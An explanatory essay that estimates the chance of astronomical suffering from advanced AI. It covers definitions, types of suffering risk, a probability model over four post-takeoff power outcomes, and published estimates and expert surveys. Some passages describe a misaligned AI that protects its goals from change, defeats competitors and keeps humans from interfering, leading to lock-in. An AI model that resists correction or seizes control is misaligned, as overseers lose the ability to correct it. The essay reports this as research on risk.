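# Estimating the probability of astronomical suffering from advanced AI, before and after superintelligence

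## What suffering risks from AI are, and what their probability means

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond everything that people and animals on Earth have gone through so far, though writers set the exact threshold differently. The sufferers need not be human, and much of the writing on s-risks is about animals and minds that might one day run on computers. The idea dates from the early 2010s. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, has estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide work on it.

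Writers on s-risks often return to the historical example of factory farming. Industrial growth made people richer, and it also made it cheap to raise animals in enormous numbers. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, puts the number of land animals killed for meat at 10 billion or more a year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020. Their suffering was an unintended result of meeting demand as cheaply as possible. Baumann (2018) points out in *A typology of s-risks* that even this does not count as an s-risk that has come true, because an s-risk has to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. Factory farming is good evidence that a more capable society can multiply suffering without meaning to, but a single precedent is weak evidence about how often that happens. DiGiovanni also lists trends in the other direction, such as better human health, wider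 moral concern and the prospect of cultivated meat.

Extinction ends all lives, including good ones, whereas an s-risk is realized when a vast number of bad lives occur. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of an introductory talk, rates risks by scope (how many beings an event affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). Extinction scores high on both because it removes everything of value for all future generations. An s-risk is more severe because it adds something worse than nothing.

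Extinction and astronomical suffering can each occur without the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy beings in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The event is still an s-risk, even though civilisation flourishes and only about one being in ten billion suffers. Both outcomes can also occur together, if an AI kills everyone and then builds things that suffer. The remedies differ too. A disaster shelter may save humanity from extinction without reducing suffering in the future that follows, while a superintelligent AI that reliably switched itself off after a thousand years would do a lot to prevent endless suffering but little to prevent extinction. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, treats the two dangers together partly because a measure against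 one may make the other more likely.

### Incidental, agential and natural suffering

The usual classification, from Baumann, divides suffering risks by cause. *Incidental* suffering is a by-product of some other aim. For example, a firm might train billions of programs that learn faster when something like pain follows a mistake, and that really feel it. Nobody at the firm wants the pain, but removing it would cost money. Baumann takes the possibility seriously because pain evolved in animals, which suggests that it is an efficient way to learn. *Agential*, or deliberate, suffering is harm that somebody intends, as when a sadistic dictator uses advanced technology to punish his enemies indefinitely. *Natural* suffering involves no powerful agent, as when wild animals on a great many planets starve, fall ill and eat one another. If humans had carried the animals there, the suffering would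 count as incidental.

Baumann worries least about natural s-risks. Nobody has observed alien life, and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on an astronomical scale. AI would not cause these risks, so an estimate of the risk from AI can mostly leave them out.

Conflict is hard to place in this scheme. Two powers may both dislike suffering, yet one threatens to create a great deal of it unless the other yields, and carries out the threat when the other refuses. Baumann and DiGiovanni both classify this as agential suffering, since somebody does the harm on purpose. The 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk separates it from evil intent, since neither side values the suffering for its own sake. The second classification is more useful for estimating probability. The risk from sadism depends on who gains power and what they are like, while a failed threat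 requires only rivals who cannot reach a deal, and ordinary rivals often fail to reach one.

Baumann calls his examples informed guesses and thinks that together they might cover only a small part of the total, with the rest coming from scenarios nobody has imagined yet. A probability estimate built from named scenarios will tend to miss the unimagined ones unless it includes an allowance for them.

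### Why AI is at the centre

Nearly all of these scenarios require more control over resources and minds than anyone has today. The most likely source of such control is *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive work. Forecasters use much the same definition, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if it takes weeks or months and slow if it takes years. It could be fast because AI that is good at AI research helps build its successor, which is even better at it.

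DiGiovanni gives several reasons why such systems matter for suffering. Software is easy to copy, so a task that once needed a workforce needs only more computers. An AI may also pursue a goal far more consistently than people do. Human rulers die, and their successors change their minds. But an AI with its own goals has a reason to protect them from change, because a successor with different goals would be worse at achieving the current ones. If the same AI is also strong enough to defeat its competitors and keep humans from interfering, the result could be *lock-in*, the point after which a state of the world becomes very hard to change. This argument applies to the extent that advanced AI is an agent with stable final goals. A system that merely carries out short tasks for its users would give much less cause for this worry.

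*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI to pursue what its designers or users intend, and a *misaligned* AI is one that pursues something else. A standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Without any ill will, it might run simulations of feeling creatures to learn something useful for production, or create worker programs that are guided by pain, as people are when they touch a hot stove. DiGiovanni argues that alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent such suffering. An aligned AI would serve even a cruel owner, and decent owners may not care about minds unlike their own. A misaligned AI might have goals whose pursuit involves no suffering.

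Those unfamiliar minds would mostly be *digital minds*, which run on computer hardware and may have experiences. One kind would be an upload, a detailed copy of a human brain in software. The 2017 talk illustrates this with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator wants an uploaded woman to work as a household controller. When she refuses, he speeds up her clock so that she goes through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He does this as part of his job, without any particular cruelty. People disagree about whether any program could suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk claims that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow it in principle, which is a much weaker claim than that any likely program would suffer.

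The number of powers that emerge from takeoff also matters. If one AI, or one group of people controlling AI, becomes dominant, the future depends mainly on the goals of that AI or group. In a *multipolar* outcome, several AI systems or AI-backed blocs hold comparable power, and the future also depends on whether they trade and keep agreements or threaten and fight each other.

### Degrees of belief

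A life insurer can look up how many 60-year-olds died last year. Nobody can look up how many superintelligences caused astronomical suffering. A probability for such an event has to be a *subjective probability*, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes, on the evidence available, that the event will happen. The number has a definite meaning all the same. Someone who gives an event 5% should find a bet on it exactly as attractive as a bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 5 red balls and 95 white ones. That makes beliefs about quite different things comparable, and it also exposes them to arithmetic. (The figures in the next three paragraphs are invented, to show how the arithmetic behaves.)

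Take first an event that needs several things to go wrong together. The rule is to multiply, each time using the probability of the next step given that the earlier ones have happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose an s-risk requires that superintelligence arrives, that digital minds can suffer, that whoever holds power creates them in vast numbers, and that nobody then prevents their suffering. If each step has a 50% probability, the overall probability is about 6%, but if each has a 20% probability, it is 0.16%. Modest disagreements about every step therefore produce a large disagreement about the overall probability.

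Having several alternative routes to a disaster, by contrast, makes it more likely. If there are ten independent routes, each with a chance of 1%, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its 2016 article, and the Center for Reducing Suffering both argue on this basis that every particular scenario may be improbable while the chance of some s-risk is not negligible. The 2016 article adds that people tend to underestimate such "either-or" probabilities, sometimes rating the whole as less likely than one of its parts. Additional routes do raise the probability, but by less than this calculation suggests, because the routes to an s-risk are not independent. Most of them require digital minds that can suffer, so most would fail if such minds are impossible. If all ten routes happened or failed together, the chance of at least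 one happening would be close to 1%. For partly connected routes, it is somewhere between 1% and 9.6%.

These beliefs should also change with the evidence. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of how likely the evidence is if the claim is true to how likely it is if the claim is false. Someone who gives a claim a 20% probability holds odds of 1 to 4. She then finds evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so her odds become 2 to 4 and her probability rises to one third. Evidence so clearly tied to the outcome is rare for s-risks. Baumann notes the lack of clear feedback for scenarios without precedent, so the starting probability continues to matter for a long time. DiGiovanni mentions two general reasons to start with a low probability: there is no direct evidence of s-risks, and most intelligent agents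 have reasons to shape the future towards goals other than suffering.

### Who wants the number

The probability of s-risks matters mostly to people deciding where to put their money or working years. 80,000 Hours lists s-risks among its "emerging priorities", separately from core problems such as loss of control over AI and engineered pandemics, and a reader choosing between these needs some idea of how likely each is. According to the 2017 talk, s-risks are by definition the worst risks in scope and severity, but working on them would still make no sense if their probability were zero or if nobody could reduce it. How much the exact probability matters depends on a person's values. Someone who puts preventing extreme suffering before everything else may need only a small probability to be convinced, while someone who cares as much about creating happy lives will want to know whether the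 chance is nearer one in ten or one in a million.

It is harder to decide how much weight a very small probability deserves. An astronomical harm multiplied by almost any probability outweighs every other concern. Critics call this a new version of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a slim chance of hell makes it prudent to obey religious commands. The Center on Long-Term Risk rejects the comparison. It argues that Pascal had no defensible ground for thinking one hell more likely than its rivals, while the case for s-risks starts from scientific theories and from technologies that people already expect for other reasons. That seems a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't establish how likely s-risks are, and someone could accept the whole argument and still estimate the probability at one in a million.

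### How near superintelligence may be

Forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, after the research group METR concluded that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Outsiders cannot check much of the basis for these forecasts because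 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By contrast, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small speed-up in its own models' progress on a measure similar to METR's.

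## Defining the event and dividing it into paths

If superintelligence may be only a year or two away, anyone estimating the risk of astronomical suffering should specify the event and the date by which it must happen. Otherwise two people who agree completely about what will happen can still give estimates of 1% and 10%. Philosophers have the same difficulty with existential catastrophe. Greaves surveys the rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds that human extinction is a useful concept but leaves out some cases of interest.

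### Three definitions

The most common definition of an s-risk compares future suffering with past suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, count a danger as an s-risk if it could lead to severe suffering on a scale "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". This Earth-history definition has a fixed baseline, because future events can't change how much people and animals have already suffered. It also ignores happiness, so a future with enough severe suffering counts however many good lives it contains.

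Sotala and Gloor distinguish such futures from two other kinds of bad future. In a *net suffering outcome*, more people live mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones at some point in time. The outcome is *pan-generational* if the miserable lives also outnumber the happy ones among all the people who will ever live. If humanity shrank to a million people, most of them miserable, that would be a net suffering outcome with far less than an astronomical amount of suffering. The earlier example, with 10³⁵ happy and 10²⁵ unhappy beings, contains astronomical suffering but is not a net suffering outcome, because nearly everyone is happy.

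The 2016 article by the Center on Long-Term Risk defines s-risks by suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", which is vaguer than the comparison with Earth's history. If computers on a single planet produced a thousand times as much suffering as has ever occurred on Earth, that would meet the Earth-history definition, but it is unclear whether the suffering would be cosmically significant. The choice of definition could change the probability estimate, because a disaster on one planet may well be easier to bring about than one that spans galaxies.

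The future with 10³⁵ happy beings also drew an objection from a reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund*, which announced a fund for reducing s-risks from AI. The reader called that future "a pretty amazing outcome" and saw no reason to prevent it. One of the fund's managers replied that they were already considering narrowing the definition to the few percent of scenarios that account for most of the future's expected suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk later adopted a relative definition, under which the suffering has to be significant compared with *expected future suffering*, the average amount of suffering over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. DiGiovanni explains that this average includes only suffering that life from Earth may be able to influence, so it excludes, for example, animals starving in galaxies that nobody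 can reach.

An example with invented figures shows how the two definitions can classify the same outcome differently. Take all the suffering on Earth so far as one unit. A forecaster gives a 1% chance to a war between AI powers that would cause 10¹² units of suffering, and a 10% chance to an economy of digital workers that would cause 10⁶ units. Her expected future suffering is 10¹⁰ units from the war plus 10⁵ from the worker economy. The worker economy would cause a million times as much suffering as Earth's entire history, so it is an s-risk under the Earth-history definition. But that is only a ten-thousandth of the suffering she expects, so it is not an s-risk under the relative definition. If she then learns that the war cannot happen, her expected suffering falls to 10⁵ units. The worker economy would cause ten times that amount, so it becomes an s-risk under the relative definition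 even though its probability and severity have not changed.

A reader raised this problem in the same comment thread, along with a second one. If a catastrophe is almost certain, the expected suffering already includes it, so its occurrence barely raises the total. On one reading of the relative definition, a nearly certain catastrophe would therefore not be an s-risk. The reader proposed comparing the world in which the event happens with the world in which it does not. This solves the second problem, but whether an event counts as an s-risk still depends on beliefs about unrelated events.

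The relative definition makes sense for a donor, who wants to know where most of the preventable suffering lies, but it is a poor basis for a probability because it is circular. Expected future suffering depends on the probability and size of every possible disaster, so one would have to finish the estimate before knowing which events it should cover. The worked example therefore uses the Earth-history definition and takes "vastly" to mean by a factor of at least a hundred.

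The threshold of a hundred matters less than which animals the comparison includes. About 100 billion people have ever lived, for well under a hundred years each on average, so human history adds up to less than 10¹³ years of life. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a million of those minds were miserable (an invented share), they would experience 10¹⁹ years of misery every year. That is at least a million times the human total, even if every human being had been miserable from birth to death, so raising the threshold from a hundred to ten thousand would make no difference. Including insects would make a very large difference, because they outnumber people by something like a billion to one and have existed for hundreds of millions of years. If an insect's year counts as much as a person's, the same star would need hundreds of millions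 of years to equal Earth's past. The worked example counts only people and other vertebrates. This is a convention to fix the threshold and implies nothing about whether insects suffer.

A drawback of the Earth-history definition is that it groups very different futures together. It covers both a flourishing galaxy with rare pockets of torment and a universe that is nothing but torment. The 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard that universe as humanity reaching its full potential, in which case it would be an s-risk but not an existential catastrophe in the usual sense, which requires the loss of most of that potential. A published probability of existential catastrophe is therefore not an upper bound on the probability of an s-risk.

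### Two ways to date the event

A deadline is also ambiguous, because one could date an s-risk to when the total suffering passes the threshold or to when that suffering becomes very hard to avert. These moments can be decades apart.

Suppose a ruling party uses AI well short of superintelligence to read every message, run the police and arrest opponents before they can organise. Its doctrine already demands endless punishment for its enemies, and nobody can remove the party from power any more. Two years later, its engineers build superintelligence. Thirty years after that, the party is punishing enough uploads of its enemies to pass the threshold. The disaster happens thirty years after superintelligence if dated by the threshold, but two years before it if dated by the lock-in. Estimates that used threshold dates would omit this future from both the period before superintelligence and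 the first decade after it.

The lock-in date is more useful, mainly because it marks when people lose the ability to change the outcome. DiGiovanni makes a similar argument about where to direct effort. Nobody can foresee the effects of an action over thousands of years, but people may be able to foresee whether it makes the world more likely to enter a *persistent state*, one that lasts for a very long time. Threshold dates would also make the answer depend heavily on engineering, since an AI might need centuries to build computers around many stars even if nobody could have stopped it from its first year onward.

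People cannot observe lock-in dates directly. A regime that looks permanent may collapse, and observers may recognise a real point of no return only much later. DiGiovanni also mentions that the world could drift gradually towards a persistent state, in which case no single day is decisive. To handle such cases, the worked example dates lock-in to the moment after which a well-informed observer would give less than a one in ten chance that anyone will still prevent the suffering. One in ten is again a convention. A threshold of one in five would make some lock-in dates earlier, which would move some disasters from one period to another.

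The window runs for ten years from when the first superintelligence exists anywhere. Some terrible futures will fall outside it. DiGiovanni describes how people might settle space before they have thought together about what they value, and then find it very difficult to coordinate against suffering because their civilisations are so far apart. If the settlers leave forty years after superintelligence, and the suffering could easily have been averted until then, it does not count towards the estimate, however bad it becomes.

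The event in the worked example is therefore that digital minds eventually undergo at least a hundred times as much severe suffering as all people and other vertebrates on Earth have so far, and that this becomes very hard to avert no later than ten years after the first superintelligence arrives. The estimate covers lock-in both before and after that arrival, and each such future belongs to the period in which it became very hard to avert.

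### The formula

The model assumes that someone builds superintelligence. It then considers who ends up in power and how each kind of power could lead to the event:

P = m × Σ P(outcome) × [1 − (1 − i)(1 − d)(1 − k)]

The sign Σ means that one works out the expression to its right for each of the four outcomes and adds up the results.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | the chance of the event, given that someone builds superintelligence |
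| m | the chance that digital minds can suffer |
| P(outcome) | the chance of outcome A, B, C or D; the four chances add up to 1 |
| i | the chance that incidental suffering brings about the event, given the outcome and given that digital minds can suffer |
| d | the same chance for deliberate suffering, including near misses |
| k | the same chance for suffering through conflict |

The four outcomes describe who holds power after takeoff. In outcome A, accountable human institutions hold power, meaning the people they govern can correct or replace them. In B, a small human group holds power, such as a junta or the leadership of one company. In C, one misaligned AI holds power. In D, the multipolar outcome, several rival powers exist and none dominates. Two democracies with comparable AI systems still belong under D, because each has to take the other into account however it is governed.

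The outcomes must not overlap, or the sum would count some futures twice. Power may change hands several times in ten years, so the outcome is the first arrangement that settles after takeoff. If a company loses control of its superintelligence within weeks and the AI takes over, the outcome is C. If rival powers coexist for six years until one defeats the rest, the outcome is D, and any suffering from their war counts as conflict under D.

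The paths i, d and k differ in what the suffering is for. Suffering is incidental (i) if the agent responsible would switch to a painless method that worked equally well and took no more resources. A firm that runs suffering worker programs would switch, but a sadist would not, because he wants the suffering. A *near miss* is an attempt to give an AI human values that almost succeeds and causes more suffering than plain failure would. DiGiovanni's example is an AI that cares about minds but has a flawed idea of happiness, and so creates as many minds as it can in states that are really misery. This AI would also refuse the painless method, because those states are its goal, so near misses fall under d with deliberate suffering. The conflict path (k) covers suffering used to pressure a rival or to carry out a threat against one. An AI without rivals has hardly anyone to threaten, so the probability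 of this suffering should differ greatly between outcomes, which is why conflict has its own symbol.

Each path has a separate value for each of the four outcomes, which makes twelve values. The model also uses m and the chances of the four outcomes. The fourth chance follows from the other three, so the model has sixteen independent inputs.

### Combining the paths

The expression in square brackets subtracts from 1 the chance that no path leads to suffering, as in the earlier calculation with ten routes. Simply adding i, d and k would count a future more than once if it contained suffering from more than one path.

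These figures are invented, and are much too high to be serious estimates, to make the effect visible. Suppose that for one outcome i is 10%, d is 5% and k is 20%. The chance that none of the three paths produces the event is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 68.4%, so the chance that at least one does is 31.6%. Adding the three chances would give 35%. With 50%, 40% and 30%, adding would give an impossible 120%, while the formula gives 79%. For chances of about 1% each, the two methods give almost the same result. If the outcome in the first example has a probability of 30% and m is 50%, it contributes 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.316 to P, or about 4.7 percentage points.

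The formula assumes that the paths are independent within each outcome, which is probably not quite true. A ruling group that cares nothing for digital minds is more likely both to exploit them for work and to punish them. This kind of overlap makes the true chance lower than the formula gives. In the example, it could be as low as 20%, the chance of the most likely path, if the other two occurred only along with it. If no two paths could occur in the same future, it would be 35%. The formula's result of 31.6% is near the top of that range, so it is more likely to overstate the combined chance than to understate it by much. Dividing the future into outcomes already removes one important source of dependence, because a sadistic dictator and a war between rival AI systems mostly belong to different outcomes.

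### Why m stands outside the sum

The 2017 talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk names artificial sentience and superintelligent AI as the technologies behind the most plausible s-risks. The model takes superintelligence as given and represents sentience by m. This factor multiplies the whole sum because whether digital minds can suffer does not depend on who wins power or what they want. If they cannot suffer, no path leads to astronomical suffering in any outcome, even one in which a cruel ruler tries to cause it.

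Including m separately in each path would treat digital minds' capacity to suffer as three independent events. Suppose, again with invented figures, that m and all three path chances are 50%. Each path would then have a 25% chance, and at least one would occur with a chance of about 58%. That is too high, because there is a 50% chance that no digital mind can suffer. Applying m once, after combining the paths, gives about 44%. P cannot exceed m, so a person who is nearly certain that programs cannot suffer will get a tiny P from this model, whatever she thinks about dictators and wars.

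Here m is only the probability that at least some digital minds that people or AI systems could actually build are able to suffer. The path values account for whether those include the minds that somebody has a practical reason to run. If only detailed copies of animal brains can suffer, and worker programs that need little compute cannot, then i, the value for the incidental path, should be low even when m is high. The same discovery would lower d and k much less, because someone who wants to cause suffering, or to threaten a rival with it, can choose the kind of mind that suffers.

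### What the model leaves out

The estimate leaves out all biological suffering. Ten billion people tormented for ten thousand years would endure 10¹⁴ years of suffering, more than ten times as many years as all humans have lived so far. That would still fall far short of the threshold, because the comparison includes wild vertebrates. The suffering of wildlife on other planets could reach it. DiGiovanni considers that future people might spread life through space by making planets habitable or sending organisms to seed them. On average, each planet would repeat the suffering of Earth's evolutionary history, so about a hundred planets would be enough. DiGiovanni thinks the incentives for creating biological life in the far future may be fairly weak, although people who value untouched nature for its own sake might want to do it. Leaving out biological suffering makes P too low, probably by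 a small amount. The omission matters most to readers who put m close to zero, since for them biological suffering could be most of the risk.

The estimate doesn't need a separate term for scenarios that nobody has thought of. The paths group scenarios by why an agent causes suffering, so nearly any disaster caused by an agent fits one of them. The allowance for unimagined scenarios therefore belongs in i, d and k.

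The model also says nothing about worlds in which nobody builds superintelligence. An overall estimate would need the chance s that somebody builds it and the chance Q of astronomical suffering if nobody does:

overall risk = s × P + (1 − s) × Q

Sotala and Gloor discuss both halves because they think superintelligence could prevent some s-risks as well as cause others. A high P therefore doesn't show that building superintelligence makes astronomical suffering more likely unless P is also higher than Q.

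## Starting values from published estimates, surveys and reference classes

Each of the sixteen inputs can introduce error, so it helps to look at other people's estimates of the overall risk before calculating it. Few people have published one, and most of those who have compare the risk of astronomical suffering with that of human extinction without giving a percentage. The reader then has to work out what they mean by suffering and how likely extinction is.

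### Published estimates of the overall risk

In the abstract of their 2017 paper, Sotala and Gloor call s-risks comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. In the paper itself, they argue only for a "reasonable probability", describe several routes to mass suffering, and never estimate the chance of extinction for comparison. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk, Max Daniel similarly argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. 80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, though it adds that hardly anyone has studied the question. DiGiovanni takes a similar view of the worst cases. The most specific estimate comes from a commenter on an internet forum, who put the risk at a tenth of the chance of a multipolar takeoff and called this a wild guess.

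| Who | Event | Estimate | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | Severe suffering vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far | Comparable to extinction | Several routes, with and without superintelligence |
| Daniel, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017 | Severe suffering on a cosmic scale | Not much less likely than extinction from AI | Needs no technology beyond those in other AI risks; accidents and conflict are enough |
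| 80,000 Hours | Outcomes worse than human extinction | Very low, much lower than extinction | A guess; most agents seek happiness and avoid suffering |
| DiGiovanni | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than extinction | No direct evidence; most agents have other goals |
| Forum comment | S-risk from a multipolar takeoff | A tenth of the chance of such a takeoff | A wild guess; conflict needs at least two parties |

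Part of this disagreement arises because the estimates are for different events. Sotala and Gloor use the Earth-history definition, as the worked example does. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth's history because there may be so many more individuals. Its low guess applies only to futures so bad that extinction would have been better, so it is not a guess at P.

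The guess in the forum comment covers only part of P, for a different reason. Its author worries mainly about conflict and thinks humans are too weak and disorganised to offer much opposition to a single dominant AI. If outcome D had a probability of 40% (an invented figure), the guess would give 4%, which would exclude incidental suffering under a dictator or a lone misaligned AI.

### Reasons for a high or a low estimate

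Daniel starts with the objection that an s-risk would require someone evil. He agrees that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose final goal is suffering, but he thinks accidents and conflict are much more plausible causes. In one of his examples, the first digital minds cannot use written language, and people create them in very large numbers and hurt them without noticing. He also distrusts the feeling that the subject is absurd, because people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an example of something unprecedented. This warning is fair, but it applies equally to unprecedented events that will never happen.

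An AI could cause extinction whether or not programs can feel anything, whereas nearly all s-risks from AI require digital minds that can suffer. Suppose, for illustration, that m is 20%. For the two outcomes to be equally likely overall, astronomical suffering would have to be five times as likely as extinction in the worlds where digital minds can suffer. That is possible, because astronomical suffering does not require an AI to escape human control, and even accountable institutions might cause it. But Daniel does not weigh this against the need for digital minds that can suffer, so his "not much less likely" is mostly a judgement.

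Sotala and Gloor review the main grounds for optimism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once argued that a civilisation able to settle space could probably also give its members lives worth living, and hardly anyone wants the future to go badly for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor reply that people often have the means to prevent suffering and don't use them, citing an estimate that 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food was wasted. Bostrom later described how competition could gradually eliminate everything worth caring about, even in a technically advanced civilisation.

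Another argument in their review comes from Ben West, who thinks people are "not evil, just lazy" and would give up factory farming if meat grown from cells became cheaper. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour in the same way. If West is right, incidental suffering depends largely on whether painless methods are cheaper than painful ones. That is an engineering question, and nobody can answer it yet for digital minds. West accepts that the desire for efficiency could also lead to suffering, for example in computer games full of characters that can feel.

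Carl Shulman argues that a future civilisation might use some of its resources to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, or as much suffering. If producing either takes the same resources, even a slight preference for kindness would lead to more pleasure than suffering. This makes a net suffering outcome less likely, but it hardly changes the probability of the event in the worked example, because happiness elsewhere doesn't cancel the suffering. Sotala and Gloor point out that anyone who wanted to extort others could also use the ability to produce suffering so efficiently.

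On the pessimistic side, they argue that competition can push a society in directions that nobody chose. For example, nearly everyone would gain if all countries halved their armies and spent the money on infrastructure, yet no country has a reason to go first. A good life requires many things to go right, and one failure can ruin it, so undirected change is more likely to do harm than good. 80,000 Hours mentions the related idea that flourishing may require justice or beauty as well as happiness, which would make it harder to bring about than suffering. These arguments concern the direction of change more than its scale, since a future that nobody steered might contain astronomical numbers of miserable minds or no minds at all.

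This evidence makes a probability very close to zero hard to defend under the Earth-history definition, unless one is nearly certain that digital minds can't suffer. But it gives little basis for choosing between "as likely as extinction" and "a tenth as likely".

### From a comparison to a percentage

Turning "comparable to extinction" into a number requires a probability of extinction, and estimates of that also vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a mean probability of 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total at about one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI.

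Michael Aird's *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) collects many more such figures. Aird started it because an informal 2008 survey of researchers, apparently with only 13 participants, kept turning up in articles and had probably influenced people's careers. He hoped a larger collection would make readers rely less on any single number. He also gives several reasons to distrust all the estimates: there are no past human extinctions to draw data from, many estimates are quick guesses, and most of the people who make them were already worried about the risks.

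The entries in *xrisk questions*, a data file that appears to draw on Aird's collection, support his point. Its estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI range from 0.05% to 50%. When asked how much failures of alignment reduce the expected value of the future, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered about 10% and explained, "I made up 10%, it’s kind of a random number." The meaning of an estimate can also change as people copy it. The file lists Ord's one in six as the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120, whereas *The Economics of p(doom)* gives it as the chance of extinction by 2100. The file also contains errors, such as a guess of 33–50% entered as a probability of 41.5, or 4,150%. Averaging such a collection without first reading the entries could therefore give a misleading result.

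The choice of average also matters. In July 2019, according to the same file, the median Metaculus forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 1% and the mean was 8%. A few very high forecasts can produce such a difference.

Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is between 3% and 10%. These writers don't define "comparable" or "much lower", so the factors used here are invented. If "comparable" means within a factor of three in either direction, Sotala and Gloor's claim implies a probability of astronomical suffering between 1% and 30%. If "much lower" means ten to a thousand times lower, the guess by 80,000 Hours implies a probability between 0.003% and 1% for outcomes worse than extinction. Together these ranges span a factor of ten thousand. Most of that comes from the vague wording, since the extinction figures differ by only about a factor of three.

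### What experts have answered in surveys

Surveys of AI experts have many more participants, but their questions are about other events. The research group AI Impacts asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, and one possible answer is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), each participant also received one of three more specific questions. The first question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second limited this to the next 100 years, and the third asked about the same outcome resulting from people failing to control advanced AI. The median answer to each question was 5% or 10%.

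Severe disempowerment need not involve suffering, since it would include a future in which AI systems took over all decisions and kept people comfortable. Suffering on a vast scale could also occur without human extinction or disempowerment, for example if a rich and free humanity ran trillions of programs that suffer. A respondent might include such a future under "extremely bad", but the example in brackets suggests extinction.

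Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he had emailed. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, but did not ask for their P(doom), the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The statement closest to s-risks was that some AI systems, now or in the future, may be "moral patients", beings whose welfare matters for their own sake. 57% agreed and 21% disagreed. Someone who thinks this is only 5% likely could still agree that it *may* be true, so the result doesn't supply a value for m.

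Field's most useful finding for this purpose is that experts' answers fall into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others see it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. The first group would give a misaligned AI in power (outcome C) a tiny probability and the second a large one, so averaging their estimates might produce a number that no expert believes.

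*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of different AI risks. It used the Delphi method: 272 experts rated risks anonymously over several rounds and could revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons. They rated 24 risks for the period from late 2025 to late 2030, and gave 18 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if nobody adds new safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions.

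These results don't translate directly into inputs for the model. For instance, the experts gave the concentration of power through AI an 18% chance of catastrophic harm. This is not an estimate of outcome B, a small group in power, because a $100 billion loss counts as catastrophic and can happen without a takeover. Saeri and colleagues mention that forecasting tournaments with stricter thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, produced probabilities of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. Different people took part in those tournaments, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. An s-risk is far more extreme than a $100 billion loss or 800 million deaths.

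One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems. Saeri and colleagues leave it out of their main figures and give its rating only in the supplementary material, because none of the ten kinds of harm on their scale covered harm to AI systems. They had told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, and several experts wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than any view of the risk's importance. The study reports that all 24 risks, apparently including this one, kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm even with practical safeguards. Given the experts' uncertainty about what they were rating, that figure is not an estimate of the probability of mass suffering among digital minds.

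All these surveys therefore need a further step before they say anything about suffering:

P(suffering) = P(catastrophe) × P(suffering given catastrophe) + P(no catastrophe) × P(suffering given no catastrophe)

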